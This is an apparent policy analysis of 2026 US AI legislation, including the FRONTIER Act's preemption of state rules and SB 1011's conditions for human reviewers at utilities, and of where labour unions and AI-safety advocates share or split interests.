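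The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would preserve rules for companies that only use AI. On that description, a state might still be able to require a named person to approve a frontier training run, which the June draft would have prevented, because approval isn't in any of the three areas.

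In November Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws stand, as requested in the joint letter. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses in the midterms, but without the two-thirds majorities they would need to override a veto by President Trump.

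Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that at a panel on 1 December, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. An industry representative on the panel expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. In the meantime, unions and people who fear losing control of AI share an interest in resisting the executive order and the White House framework. That shared interest would weaken if Congress offered to leave workplace rules alone.

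### Where the agendas agree, and where they part

Both groups can support federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further, as well as the four conditions that SB 1011 would have set for people who review AI at utilities. Those conditions would improve a grid engineer's working life and make it easier for her to stop a dangerous command. A rule barring AI agents from operating critical equipment without permission would also suit both groups, as long as it exempted automatic safety devices such as gas valves.

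Unions and people who fear losing control of AI both have reason to protect employees of AI companies who report a danger or stop a risky test in good faith. The June draft included whistleblower protections for AI employees. The AFL-CIO's demands for testing and legal liability would also help make AI safer.

The Teamsters and people who fear losing control of AI disagree over a permanent driver requirement. If driverless trucks turn out to be safer, people who fear losing control of AI have little reason to keep a driver in each one, while the Teamsters would still have jobs to defend, more than 200,000 by their own count. The two groups may also disagree about testing human reviewers with planted errors, because union members could lose their jobs over a bad result.

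Unions and safety advocates differ most over frontier development itself. A data-centre moratorium would put many safety advocates in conflict with the building trades. It would also divide the advocates, since Leicht doubts that such measures are good policy. Most unions would lose nothing from a rule requiring a person's informed approval before a dangerous test or training run, and the rule wouldn't stop anyone from building a data centre. Safety groups could ask unions to support it in return for help with SB 1011's conditions, but neither side seems to have proposed this publicly.
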